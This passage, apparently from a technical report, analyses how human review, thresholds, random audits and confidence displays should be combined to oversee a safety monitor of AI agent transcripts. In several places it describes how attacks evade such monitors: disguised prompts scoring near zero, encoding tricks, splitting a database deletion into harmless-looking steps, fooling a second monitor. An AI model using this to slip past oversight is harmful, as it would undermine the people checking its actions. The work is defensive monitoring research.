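*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the solution for two classes, here harmful and harmless. If $p$ is the probability of harm, the pipeline should pass an item when $p < c$, block it when $p > 1-c$, and send it to a human reviewer otherwise. With $c = 0.2$, a person reviews every item whose probability of harm is from 0.2 to 0.8.

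When the two errors have different costs, the band isn't centred on 0.5. If a review costs $r$ and the reviewer is always right, review is the cheapest action when

$$\frac{r}{C_{miss}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{FA}}$$

If a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 20 and a review costs 0.2, the band runs from 1% to 80%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, point out that such costs are often hard to state, for instance when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. In selective classification, the overseer instead sets a maximum error rate $r^*$ for the automatic decisions and maximises coverage, the share of items decided automatically, within that limit. The paper's method ranks labelled examples by confidence and searches for a cut-off that meets the limit with a statistical safety margin. On a standard set of small photographs, with a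 1% limit, the network decided 78.6% of the test images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. The guarantee holds only if new images come from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

When harm is rare, a monitor that passes everything has a very low error rate and can also have a low ECE, so an overseer would need to limit the miss rate separately.

Learning to defer also counts the reviewer's mistakes. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, give the standard objective, which is to minimise

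$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[(1-r(x))\,\mathbb{I}[h(x)\neq y] + r(x)\,\mathbb{I}[m\neq y]\bigr]$$

Here $h(x)$ is the monitor's verdict, $m$ is the reviewer's, $y$ is the correct label, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The deferral rule $r(x)$ is 1 if the item goes to the reviewer. The best rule defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the monitor. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) notes that removing the reviewer's term gives Chow's problem. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train the classifier and the deferral rule together, because the classifier that works best with a reviewer may not be the one that works best alone. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) extends the rule to choose among several reviewers.

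Overconfidence can make this rule fail too. Suppose a reviewer is right 95% of the time and the monitor gives an item a score of 0.02. If the score is taken at face value, the monitor's "harmless" verdict is 98% likely to be right, so the monitor keeps the case. But if the monitor has the earlier slope of $b = 0.5$, the true probability of harm is 12.5%, so the verdict is only 87.5% likely to be right and the case should have gone to the reviewer. A deferral rule trained on labelled cases can learn to correct for this, but only for inputs like those in its training data.

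### The errors that never reach a reviewer

Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000) emphasise in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right. With a slope of 0.5, the review band of 1% to 80% true probability of harm corresponds to scores from about 0.0001 to 0.94. An overseer who applies 1% and 80% directly to the scores will pass an item that scores just under 0.01 without review, although its true probability of harm is about 9%. The expected loss from passing it equals that of 1.8 false alarms, nine times the loss from reviewing it.

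Fumera and colleagues propose a separate reject threshold for each class. A monitor would then have one confidence requirement for "safe" verdicts and another for "unsafe" ones. On images of farmland with five kinds of land cover, separate thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at the same rejection rate. But they tuned both methods on the test data, which favours the one with five thresholds to adjust.

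Moving thresholds works if the scores are exaggerated but still in the right order. It does little to catch harmful items that look harmless. The table shows a hypothetical day of 100,000 transcripts, 100 of them harmful.

| Score | Action | Transcripts | Average score | Harmful |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.2 | Pass | 99,000 | 0.0001 | 30 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | Review | 500 | 0.50 | 10 |
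| Above 0.8 | Block | 500 | 0.97 | 60 |

Going by the monitor's scores, about 10 of the passed transcripts and 485 of the blocked ones should be harmful, but the actual numbers are 30 and 60. Scores in the middle are also too high, as expected of a monitor tuned on data with far more harm than live traffic. Even perfect reviewers can find only the 10 harmful transcripts in their queue. They never see the 30 misses and 440 false alarms, which all occur where the monitor is most confident.

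Real attacks can also cluster at low scores. In *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026), a prompt classifier with a default threshold of 0.25 caught every attack that used Base64 encoding or an optimised string of characters. For prompts that hid a request inside a harmless-looking template, the best threshold was 0.03. A review band starting at 0.1 would have excluded any of these prompts scoring between 0.03 and 0.1.

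### How far real classifiers are from ideal ones

Suppose a monitor's verdicts are right on 90% of items. If its confidence ranked those verdicts perfectly, it could decide 90% of items automatically without a mistake and send the other 10% to people. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall short of this ideal and attribute the gap to five sources:

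- Some items are ambiguous, so even the best possible classifier would get some of them wrong.
- The model may be too simple to learn the best rule.
- Its confidence may rank wrong verdicts above right ones.
- A small labelled sample gives imprecise estimates.
- Training may be imperfect, or the inputs may have changed since.

Recalibration does little to improve the ranking. In the image tests, temperature scaling reduced the calibration error but left the gap almost unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the order of the items. With a two-label monitor, temperature scaling doesn't change which 500 verdicts are least confident, so reviewers would get the same cases.

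When Rabanser and Papernot corrupted the images more severely, the gap grew and more of the errors were confident. The gap also grew when they tested a cancer detector on images from a hospital system that hadn't supplied its training data, though neither change was chosen to fool the classifier.

The paper presents the sources as terms that add up to at least the gap, but the formula doesn't always hold. Suppose every item has a 40% chance of being harmful and a classifier calls them all harmful. At 40% coverage, the ideal accuracy is 100% and the actual accuracy is 40%, a gap of 60 points. The terms for ambiguity, model limits and ranking add up to only 40. The term for model limits is zero because it compares the classifier's accuracy with the probability of harm instead of the best achievable accuracy. The list is still useful for diagnosis, but an overseer shouldn't treat it as an exact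 breakdown of the gap. The formula also counts misses and false alarms as equally bad.

### Thresholds and a review budget

Muric and Minton start from the number of reviews a team can do and look for the best pair of thresholds within that limit. They assume calibrated scores and reviewers who never make mistakes. Their stated objective is to maximise the expected number of harmful items that the pipeline blocks or a reviewer catches. It does not penalise false alarms, so blocking everything would maximise it without any reviews. In their simulations, they avoid this by keeping the upper threshold at 0.5 or above and judging the results by F1.

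In one simulation of 10,000 scores, half come from a distribution concentrated near 0 and half from its mirror image near 1. Reviewing 20% of the items gives an F1 of about 0.93, compared with 0.88 without review.

That result changes if reviewers get tired. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model a reviewer whose accuracy rises during a short warm-up and then falls. One of their example curves, stretched over a day of 200 cases, starts at 90% and reaches almost 100% by the tenth case. After that, accuracy on case $n$ is

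$$w(n) = 0.7 + \frac{0.3}{1+e^{0.1(n-75)}}$$

Suppose ten such reviewers divide Muric and Minton's 10,000 items equally, review those with scores nearest 0.5, and are equally likely to misjudge harmful and harmless items.

| Share reviewed | Cases per reviewer | Average accuracy | F1 if reviewers are perfect | F1 if reviewers tire |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | – | 0.882 | 0.882 |
| 5% | 50 | 98.2% | 0.898 | 0.897 |
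| 10% | 100 | 91.6% | 0.910 | 0.902 |
| 20% | 200 | 80.9% | 0.930 | 0.892 |
| 30% | 300 | 77.3% | 0.946 | 0.878 |

When reviewers tire, sending them 20% of items gives worse results than sending 5%, and sending 30% gives worse results than sending none. At 20%, the scores at the edge of the review band are about 0.18 and 0.82. The monitor is wrong 18% of the time at those scores, while the reviewers are wrong 19% of the time on average and almost 30% late in the day. Doubling the team to twenty people would raise F1 from 0.892 to 0.913 when 20% of items are reviewed.

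The curve is a simulation, and real reviewers may tire faster or slower. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists whose rate of correctly clearing healthy mammograms fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. They adjust the deferral rule during the day based on the reviewer's recent right and wrong decisions, while Zhang and colleagues adjust it based on the number of cases already reviewed. A review team can do a simple version of this by putting the most important cases first.

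Muric and Minton also applied their method to a real record-matching system and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs reviewed. They had no correct labels for those pairs, so they calculated the estimate from the system's scores, assuming the scores were calibrated. An overconfident system would get an equally high estimate, because more extreme scores lower the expected number of errors.

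### Other reasons to send a case to a person

When two monitors disagree about an item, it can be sent to a reviewer even if one of them confidently passed it. Rabanser and Papernot's result for averaged networks supports the general idea that several models can rank items better than one. But comparing monitors won't flag a disguise that works on both, as some of Leong's prompts did.

The stakes of an action can also justify a review whatever the score. The earlier lower limit on the probability of harm is roughly $e\pi$ when harm is rare, where $e$ is the share of harmful items with a perfect disguise and $\pi$ is the base rate. Review is therefore cheaper than passing even the cleanest item if

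$$C_{miss} > \frac{r}{e\pi}$$

If 0.1% of items are harmful, 20% of those are disguised, and a human review is one-fifth as bad as a false alarm, a person should check every database deletion by an agent when wrongly allowing one would be worse than 1,000 false alarms. An attacker can't easily make deleting a database look low-stakes, but might split the deletion into smaller steps that each seem harmless.

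A fixed threshold can also reflect high stakes, though more crudely. *Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (Hagbe, Gounou and Zimé, 2026) describes a system for crop insurance, where a missed loss leaves a farmer without a payout. A small model sends every photograph it scores above a damage threshold to a specialist model, including those it classifies with high confidence. At a threshold of 0.5, it missed 2.6% of damaged crops and reduced the specialist's workload by 13.2%. At 0.6, the workload fell by 22.6%, but the miss rate rose to 7.1%. The small model escalated more cases when photographs were blurred or noisy, but an attacker would look for changes that make it escalate fewer.

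A third reason to send a case to a human reviewer is novelty. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity rejection, for items near the boundary between classes, from novelty rejection, for items unlike the training data. A separate novelty filter examines the input before the classifier does, so it can stop an item that would have received a confident score, but it doesn't learn from the classifier's mistakes.

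Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, get both kinds of rejection from conformal prediction, using sets of plausible labels as Leong's system does. If both labels fit, the item is ambiguous, and if neither fits, it is novel. A set with both labels is never wrong and an empty set always is, so with an overall error rate of $\varepsilon$, the error rate of the automatic decisions is

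$$\frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{neither label fits})}{P(\text{exactly one label fits})}$$

Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 5%, exactly one label fits 60% of items, and neither label fits 1%. Then 6.7% of the automatic decisions are wrong, rather than the 5% an overseer might expect. The guarantee also assumes that every ordering of the old and new items was equally likely, which isn't true when an attacker adapts to the monitor. Sending unfamiliar items to reviewers misses attacks written in ordinary language, and a new product feature can fill the queue with harmless but unfamiliar requests.

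### Auditing a random sample of passed items

Each of these rules leaves some passed items unreviewed, and an attacker can try to keep their own items among these. A random audit gives every passed item the same chance of review. Its results also show how much harm the other rules miss.

Suppose a share $q$ of passed items is harmful. The probability that $n$ randomly chosen items are all harmless is $(1-q)^n$. To find the largest $q$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

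$$(1-q)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is called the rule of three. Geifman and El-Yaniv's error bound reduces to the same equation when a test sample contains no errors. For 3,000 harmless items, the equation gives the 0.1% limit mentioned earlier. If reviewers find one harmful item among the 3,000, the limit rises to about 0.16%.

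The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise all harm. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles and the team needs 6,000 clean items to get back to 0.1%.

Even a rate just under 0.1% could leave over 900 harmful transcripts among the 949,100 that the earlier monitor didn't flag, out of 1,000,000. The monitor actually missed 50. An audit of 3,000 unflagged transcripts would have had only a 15% chance of including any of them, and a 95% chance would take about 57,000 reviews. If there were a single targeted attack, such as an attempt to steal a particular company's data, the audit would have a 0.3% chance of including it.

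An audit can also find nothing despite a short attack. If reviewers check 100 passed items a day for 30 days and find none harmful, the harmful share of passed items probably averaged below 0.1% for the month. But that share would average 0.1% if it were 3% on one day and zero on the other 29, so the audit can't rule out a serious attack on any particular day.

### Dividing 500 reviews a day

The invented day of 100,000 transcripts can show how following one of these rules leaves less reviewer time for the others. Suppose the team can review 500 transcripts, and the 99,000 with low scores include 100 with high-stakes actions, 100 on which a second monitor disagrees and 100 with unfamiliar inputs. For simplicity, no transcript belongs to two groups. Reviewers recognise 80% of the harm in every group, all reviews take equally long, and stopping a harmless transcript by mistake does no harm.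 An ordinary miss does 1 unit of harm, and a high-stakes miss does 10.

| Group | Transcripts | Harmful | Harm prevented per review | Reviews under the usual rule | Reviews under a mixed rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High-stakes action | 100 | 1 | 0.080 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitors disagree | 100 | 4 | 0.032 | 0 | 100 |
| Unfamiliar input | 100 | 3 | 0.024 | 0 | 100 |
| Score from 0.2 to 0.8 | 500 | 10 | 0.016 | 500 | 100 |
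| Other passed transcripts | 98,700 | 22 | 0.0002 | 0 | 100 |

The usual rule uses all 500 reviews on middle scores and prevents 8 units of harm a day. The mixed rule finds about the same number of harmful transcripts but prevents 15.2 units, because one of the harmful transcripts it sends to review is high-stakes. This assumes that the 400 unreviewed middle-score transcripts are allowed through. Blocking them would stop another 8 harmful transcripts but also cause 392 false alarms.

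The 100 random audits prevent almost no harm directly. Using those reviews on middle scores instead would prevent another 1.6 units of harm a day, which overseers give up for the information the audits provide. At the rates in the table, reviewers would find a harmful transcript in the audits only about once every 56 days. But if a new disguise made 1% of the other passed transcripts harmful, reviewers would have a 55% chance of finding one on the first day and a 91% chance within three days.

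The best way to divide reviews among these cases depends on numbers that an overseer can only estimate. If a high-stakes miss were less than twice as bad as an ordinary one, reviewing middle scores would prevent more harm than reviewing high-stakes actions. If attackers learned to fool the second monitor, the share of disagreements that involve harmful actions might fall from 4% to 0.5%, and reviewers would prevent more harm by checking other cases. Since a real decline in attacks would also lower that share, the overseer should increase the random audits to find out which happened before reassigning the reviewers.

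## Experiments on how people use confidence scores

The calculations for dividing up a day's reviews assumed that a reviewer's judgement is independent of the monitor. But reviewers usually see the score, and it can change how carefully they look and what they conclude. The experiments on this effect used puzzles, factual claims, school marks and medical images rather than safety monitors, and in most of them the cases that mattered were more common than harm is in live traffic. So the results are better evidence for the direction of an effect than for its size.

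### Logic puzzles with a confident adviser

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone. They then saw an answer suggested by what they believed was an AI system, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers had scripted the suggestions so that 10 of the 20 were right. People in a pilot had solved only about 26% of the puzzles, so suggestions that were right half the time were still useful.

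On eight "calibrated" puzzles, the suggestion was either right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. On seven "miscalibrated" puzzles, it was either right with low confidence or wrong with high confidence. Suggestions on the other five had medium confidence. After participants saw the suggestions, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

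To measure automation bias, Fregosi and colleagues took the cases where a person had started with the right answer and the AI suggested a wrong one:

$$\text{automation bias} = \frac{\text{odds(person switches to a wrong answer)}}{\text{odds(person keeps the right answer)}}$$

The ratio was 0.14 for calibrated puzzles and 0.46 for miscalibrated ones. Both outcomes were a small share of all answers, so the ratio is close to the number of right answers dropped for each one kept. People dropped about one right answer in eight when the wrong advice had low confidence, and almost one in three when it had high confidence.

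The opposite error, in which people who started with a wrong answer refused correct advice, grew even more. A similar ratio for this error rose from 0.54 to 6.29. People rejected most of the correct advice that was labeled low-confidence.

"Miscalibrated" means something more extreme here than it does elsewhere in the study of monitors. On the miscalibrated puzzles, every high-confidence suggestion was wrong and every low-confidence one was right. An overconfident monitor's scores are exaggerated, but its high scores usually still indicate more risk than its low ones. The calibrated condition was just as extreme, since no real monitor is right every time it is confident. The gap between 20 points and 2 compares a perfect signal with an inverted one, and ordinary overconfidence would fall somewhere in between.

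The puzzles themselves may also explain part of the gap. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and each puzzle always came with the same suggestion and label. If only the labels had affected behaviour, wrong advice with medium confidence should have misled more people than wrong advice with low confidence. It misled fewer (a ratio of 0.07), which suggests that some wrong answers were more tempting than others.

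Participants also rated how useful each suggestion was on a four-point scale. Ratings averaged 2.48 for high-confidence suggestions and 1.87 for low-confidence ones, a larger gap than between calibrated puzzles (2.21) and miscalibrated ones (2.09). If a company asked its reviewers whether they liked a monitor, their answers would mostly reflect how certain it sounded rather than how well calibrated it was.

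### Fact-checkers who relied on themselves

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made too little use of a good score. In their first experiment, 1,501 Americans each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and earned 35 cents for each correct verdict. Each statement came with a probability that it was true, which the researchers had obtained from OpenAI's GPT-4o and recalibrated. The researchers told participants about the recalibration and tested whether they had understood it.

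Participants were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by copying the AI. On the hardest cases, with a score of 0.5, copying the AI is no better than tossing a coin, but people were right 62% of the time. On easier cases, with scores below 0.33 or above 0.69, they did worse than the AI alone. In a second experiment, for example, people who saw a score of 81% were right 78% of the time. Some participants overrode the AI even at 95%, according to *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring for MIT.

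Confident scores also made people work less. Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement scored at 1 than on one scored at 0.5, but they still overruled the AI too often in the confident cases.

A simple model of how people combine evidence helps explain this. Let $x$ be the AI's score, $s$ the probability a person would give from their own evidence, and $p$ their final estimate:

$$\text{logit}(p) = b \cdot \text{logit}(x) + c \cdot \text{logit}(s)$$

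If true and false statements are equally common and the two sources are independent, the correct weights are $b = c = 1$. Agarwal and colleagues estimated $b$ at 0.8 and $c$ at 1.6 for the fact-checkers. They compare this with an earlier experiment on radiologists, where $b$ was 0.26 and $c$ was 0.87. The table applies these weights to a case where the AI's score is 0.9 and the person's own evidence points to 0.2.

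| | Weight on the score | Weight on own evidence | Final estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct weights | 1 | 1 | 69% |
| Fact-checkers | 0.8 | 1.6 | 39% |
| Radiologists | 0.26 | 0.87 | 35% |

Both groups would wrongly overrule the AI, but for different reasons. The fact-checkers gave the AI's score nearly the right weight but gave their own judgment far too much. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. In a more flexible version of the model, correcting their overconfidence in their own evidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting their neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists gave their own readings about the right weight and the AI's far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice. If so, experienced reviewers of agent transcripts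 may behave more like the radiologists, though nobody has tested this with such reviewers.

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that the radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a reviewer and a monitor both notice the same suspicious command in a transcript, and each puts the probability of harm at 80%. If harm and no harm were equally likely beforehand, two independent signals of that strength would justify a probability of 94%. If both are reacting to the same command, the probability is still 80%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls this mistake correlation neglect and shows how this misuse of advice can make a person with AI help perform worse than the AI alone, or even worse than they would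 without help. According to Krass, confident predictions in the radiology experiment made the doctors more accurate than they were with no prediction, uncertain ones made them less accurate, and on average the AI made no difference.

### Too little use and too much at once

The fact-checkers ignored good advice, and many people in the puzzle experiment accepted bad advice. The same reviewer can make both mistakes. Suppose a monitor gives a verdict on each of 100 transcripts and is right on 90. A reviewer judges each transcript before seeing the monitor's verdict and is right on 70.

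| First opinion | Monitor | Transcripts | Reviewer sides with monitor | Final verdict right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 63 | – | 63 |
| Wrong | Right | 27 | 15 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | – | 0 |

The reviewer finished with 82 right, better than alone but worse than the monitor. The reviewer under-used the monitor, giving way in only 18 of their 34 disagreements although the monitor was right in 27. The reviewer also over-used it, dropping a correct opinion in three of the seven cases where the monitor was wrong.

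If the reviewer were more sceptical in general, they would wrongly accept fewer of the monitor's verdicts but wrongly reject more. Suppose they gave way a third less often, 10 times instead of 15 when the monitor was right and 2 instead of 3 when it was wrong. They would wrongly reject five more verdicts and wrongly accept one fewer, so only 78 final verdicts would be right. That is an improvement only if wrongly accepting a verdict is more than five times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, which could be the case if the monitor's mistakes are mostly missed attacks.

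In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people played a question-answering game in which they guessed first and then chose whether to adopt an AI's answer. The most common switch was from a wrong guess to a correct AI answer, but some people gave up a correct guess for a wrong answer. The teams of people and AIs were right 81.7% of the time, compared with slightly more than a third for the people alone. Even picking the best AI on the team for each question would have been right only about three-quarters of the time. So people can improve on good advice, at least when they have several AI answers and can tell them apart.

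### Not looking and not believing

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak from strong automation bias. In the weak form, a person follows the system, or takes no action because it raised no alert, without consulting readily available contrary evidence. A reviewer might pass an attack that scored 0.01 without opening the transcript. In the strong form, the person knows of the contrary evidence and follows the system anyway. The reviewer might open the transcript, see a command that copies a password file, and still pass the attack because of its score.

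They regard the weak form as a kind of negligence and the strong form as deference, because in the strong form the operator gives the system more authority than the evidence. They argue that neither form applies when there was no contrary evidence to find or when an unreasonable workload caused the error. A reviewer who has ten seconds to read a fifty-step transcript isn't biased for failing to read it, and warning that reviewer about trust won't help.

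By this definition, the ratio of 0.46 in the puzzle experiment probably overstates automation bias. The AI was right on half the puzzles, while people working alone were right on about a quarter. Switching to the AI's answer was therefore reasonable for someone unsure of their own, even when the AI turned out to be wrong.

Jovchevski and colleagues cite a clearer case from a flight simulator in 1992. When an automated checklist called for shutting down an engine that was not on fire, 75% of pilots did so, despite cockpit instruments that contradicted it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

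In *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave experts direct evidence that a mark was wrong. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 and a list of which of its five answers were correct. In one version, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from a colleague or from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair one.

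When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair mark if told that a colleague had given the harsh one, and 1.59 points if told that an AI had. The difference between these averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. The headline figure of 22% comes from a regression that adjusts for the teachers' characteristics and estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.63 points closer to the fair mark under the AI label to 0.41 points further away. However, a combined analysis found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

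The label's effect is small compared with the errors teachers made under both labels. The original mark was wrong by 3 points, and teachers were still off by an average of 1.4 to 1.9 points, even with the answer key in view. The wrong mark seems to have pulled their marks towards it regardless of who had given it. The experiment can't distinguish the weak form of automation bias from the strong form because it didn't record whether teachers read the list.

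The researchers explain this by saying that harshness makes an AI look competent. They estimate that perceived ability accounts for 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks and perceived responsibility for 47%. These shares overlap, since they add up to more than 100%. Teachers rated ability after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying a decision they had already made. The paper also reports that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that the AI label raised perceived competence.

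Monash Business School's press account, *AI blind spot*, emphasises that younger, more educated and more technologically confident teachers deferred most to harsh AI marks. The label's effect was larger in those groups, but some of the intervals overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution in comparing the groups.

Reviewers' attitudes to AI may matter more than their age. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions, people sceptical of AI found errors more reliably and were more accurate overall, while those who favoured automation relied on it too much. The researchers couldn't assign attitudes at random, so the sceptics may also have been more careful people. Sceptical reviewers would be more suitable for a monitor that makes many mistakes than for one that is usually right.

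### What a warning achieves

The easiest remedy is to tell people that the AI can be wrong. Vicente and Matute tested this at the University of Deusto in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), using an invented disease. Participants classified images of tissue by whether most cells were dark or light. They first practised until they could do it. Then an AI advised them on 60 images. Its advice was wrong on the 10 images with 40% dark cells and 60% light cells, and correct on the other 50. Finally, participants classified 25 images without the AI.

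In the first experiment, 175 students heard either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The table shows the students' error rates on the type of image the AI got wrong.

| What participants heard | Errors with the AI | Errors after its removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "20% are wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% are correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Nothing | 29% | 19% |

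Mentioning errors seemed to work better on average than mentioning accuracy, and Vicente and Matute recommend it. The evidence for choosing one over the other is weak, because the two informed groups did not differ significantly. The clearest difference was between the "20% are wrong" group and the uninformed group, and it appeared only in the second half of the assisted images, after the uninformed students had come to follow the AI more.

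Knowing roughly how often the AI erred was not enough to keep people from following its wrong advice. The uninformed students later estimated its error rate at 22%, closer to the actual 17% than either informed group's estimate, yet they followed wrong advice most often. They had noticed that the AI made mistakes but had not worked out which images it got wrong.

A second experiment, with 198 people, tested a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can be biased. People who read the warning made errors on about 17% of the images with wrong advice, while people who did not read it made errors on about 30%. Whether the AI's mistakes were false alarms or misses made no significant difference. In a third experiment, warned participants with AI help still made more errors than participants without AI.

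The warnings did little harm in this task because people didn't need the AI. In the first experiment, all three groups did about equally well on images with correct advice. But in the example of 100 transcripts, where the monitor has more information than the reviewer, general scepticism lowered accuracy. A more specific warning, such as "this monitor often misses instructions hidden in encoded text", would avoid some of that loss. Megalokonomou similarly argues, in Monash Business School's account, that training has to show people how and when their judgement is likely to fail.

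### Can exaggerated confidence help?

If people make too little use of a score, a designer could make the score look more certain than it is. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tried this in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*. They used thousands of interactions to model how people respond to AI advice, then altered the displayed confidence to produce the best final answers. In tests on four tasks with hundreds of participants, the altered confidence improved people's final answers even when the original confidence was well calibrated.

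For example, people in the fact-checking experiment gave their own evidence twice the weight of the score. An overconfident monitor with the earlier slope of $b = 0.5$ doubles the log odds, so it would display a true probability of 0.9 as 0.988. A person with the fact-checkers' weights and contrary evidence of 0.2 would then arrive at 79% and give the right verdict, because the monitor's overconfidence offsets the low weight they give its score. If the monitor had displayed 0.9, they would have arrived at 39%.

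They cancel only for decisions made at 50%. The person's final estimates are still too extreme, so someone who should block items at a 5% probability of harm would pass items with a true probability of up to about 14%. When the monitor is wrong, exaggeration also makes its mistakes more persuasive, as happened with the high-confidence wrong suggestions in the puzzle experiment. Fregosi and colleagues conclude that the method may suit simple settings but is risky when the stakes are high or the task is demanding.

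The benefit of distorting scores may also wear off. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best distortion for their fact-checkers, which would turn every score of 0.75 or more into 1 and every score of 0.32 or less into 0. If people kept responding as before, accuracy would be 74.7%. Once they had learned what the displayed scores meant, it would be 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% they achieved with undistorted scores. A displayed 1 could then mean anything from 0.75 upwards, so the distortion would only have removed information. These are predictions, and nobody measured how quickly people would learn. A reviewer who seldom finds out whether a verdict was right might never learn what the displayed scores mean.

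For a safety monitor, the main danger is at the low end of the scale. Rounding a score of 0.05 down to 0 discourages reviewers from checking the items where a disguised attack is likely to be.

### What to show a reviewer, and when

In Agarwal and colleagues' second experiment, each of 2,000 people judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The time is an average over all statements, including those the AI decided, which count as zero.

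| What people saw | Who decided | Accuracy | Time per statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No individual score | People | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| Exact score | People | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| One of three bands | People | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| Exact score | AI if confident, otherwise people | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| No individual score | AI if confident, otherwise people | 74.7% | 16 seconds |

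Hiding the score lowered performance by 3.4 points when people decided every case. When the AI decided the cases with confident scores and people decided the rest, hiding the score made no significant difference, because a score near 0.5 gave people little new information. An overseer who sends reviewers only the cases with middling scores could therefore hide those scores with little loss, and the radiology results suggest that hiding them might even help.

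Replacing the exact score with three bands made no significant difference either. Participants saw the average probability for the band (24%, 57% or 81%), not a coloured light or a word. Fregosi and colleagues used words because people disagree about what numbers mean, noting that earlier studies had treated 75% as high confidence in one case and medium in another. None of these experiments compared words with numbers for the same advice. One advantage of bands for an overconfident monitor is that an overseer can label each with its measured share of harmful items instead of displaying 0.998.

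Letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about worked best, and its advantage over having people decide everything may grow as AI improves. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of statements by itself. Agarwal and colleagues predict 83.0% accuracy if people see every score and make every decision, and 86.7% if people decide only the 13.9% of statements the model is uncertain about. These predictions assume that people would respond to a given score as they did in 2024. When the researchers checked 20 of the model's apparent mistakes, 12 came from wrong or ambiguous labels in the test.

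This arrangement worked because the scores were calibrated and no one was trying to evade the AI. If someone were, the same rule would keep reviewers away from the monitor's confident mistakes. Humans therefore need to review some confident cases, and the argument for hiding the score is stronger in those reviews. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that when people saw a score below 0.25, they searched less, and verdicts based on their own evidence alone would have been right 2.7 percentage points less often. People auditing a random sample of passed items may look less carefully at all of them if they see a score of 0.01 beside each one.

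As a compromise, overseers can ask reviewers to judge before they see the score, which gives the overseer an independent opinion and a record of every change of mind. Fregosi and colleagues had everyone answer first, so their experiment can't show how much this helps. But even after answering first, participants who had been right and then received confident wrong advice still gave up their answer almost a third of the time. Overseers could escalate any case where the reviewer's first judgement differs from the monitor's verdict, instead of asking the reviewer to settle it alone.

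The evidence on feedback has a similar gap. The fact-checkers learned the correct answer after every statement, yet their accuracy barely improved over dozens of them. Every group received feedback, so its effect is unknown. *AI, Take the Wheel* recommends showing people, as they work, which subjects the AI has gotten right and wrong, rather than giving them a single accuracy figure at the start. For a monitor, that could be a running count of confirmed misses for each type of attack. The count would come from audits and incidents, since reviewers rarely learn whether an ordinary transcript contained an attack.

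Jovchevski and colleagues propose adding friction with "reflection machines", which prompt operators to think a recommendation over, and "defeaters", which give them reasons to doubt it. They argue for both on philosophical grounds and did not test them. The two forms of automation bias probably need different kinds of friction. Operators who don't look at the transcript could be required to mark the step that supports their verdict before closing the transcript. Operators who look and then defer to the score would benefit more from a defeater, such as a past attack that resembled the current transcript and also scored 0.01.

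## Laboratory studies of false alarms, missed events and rare targets

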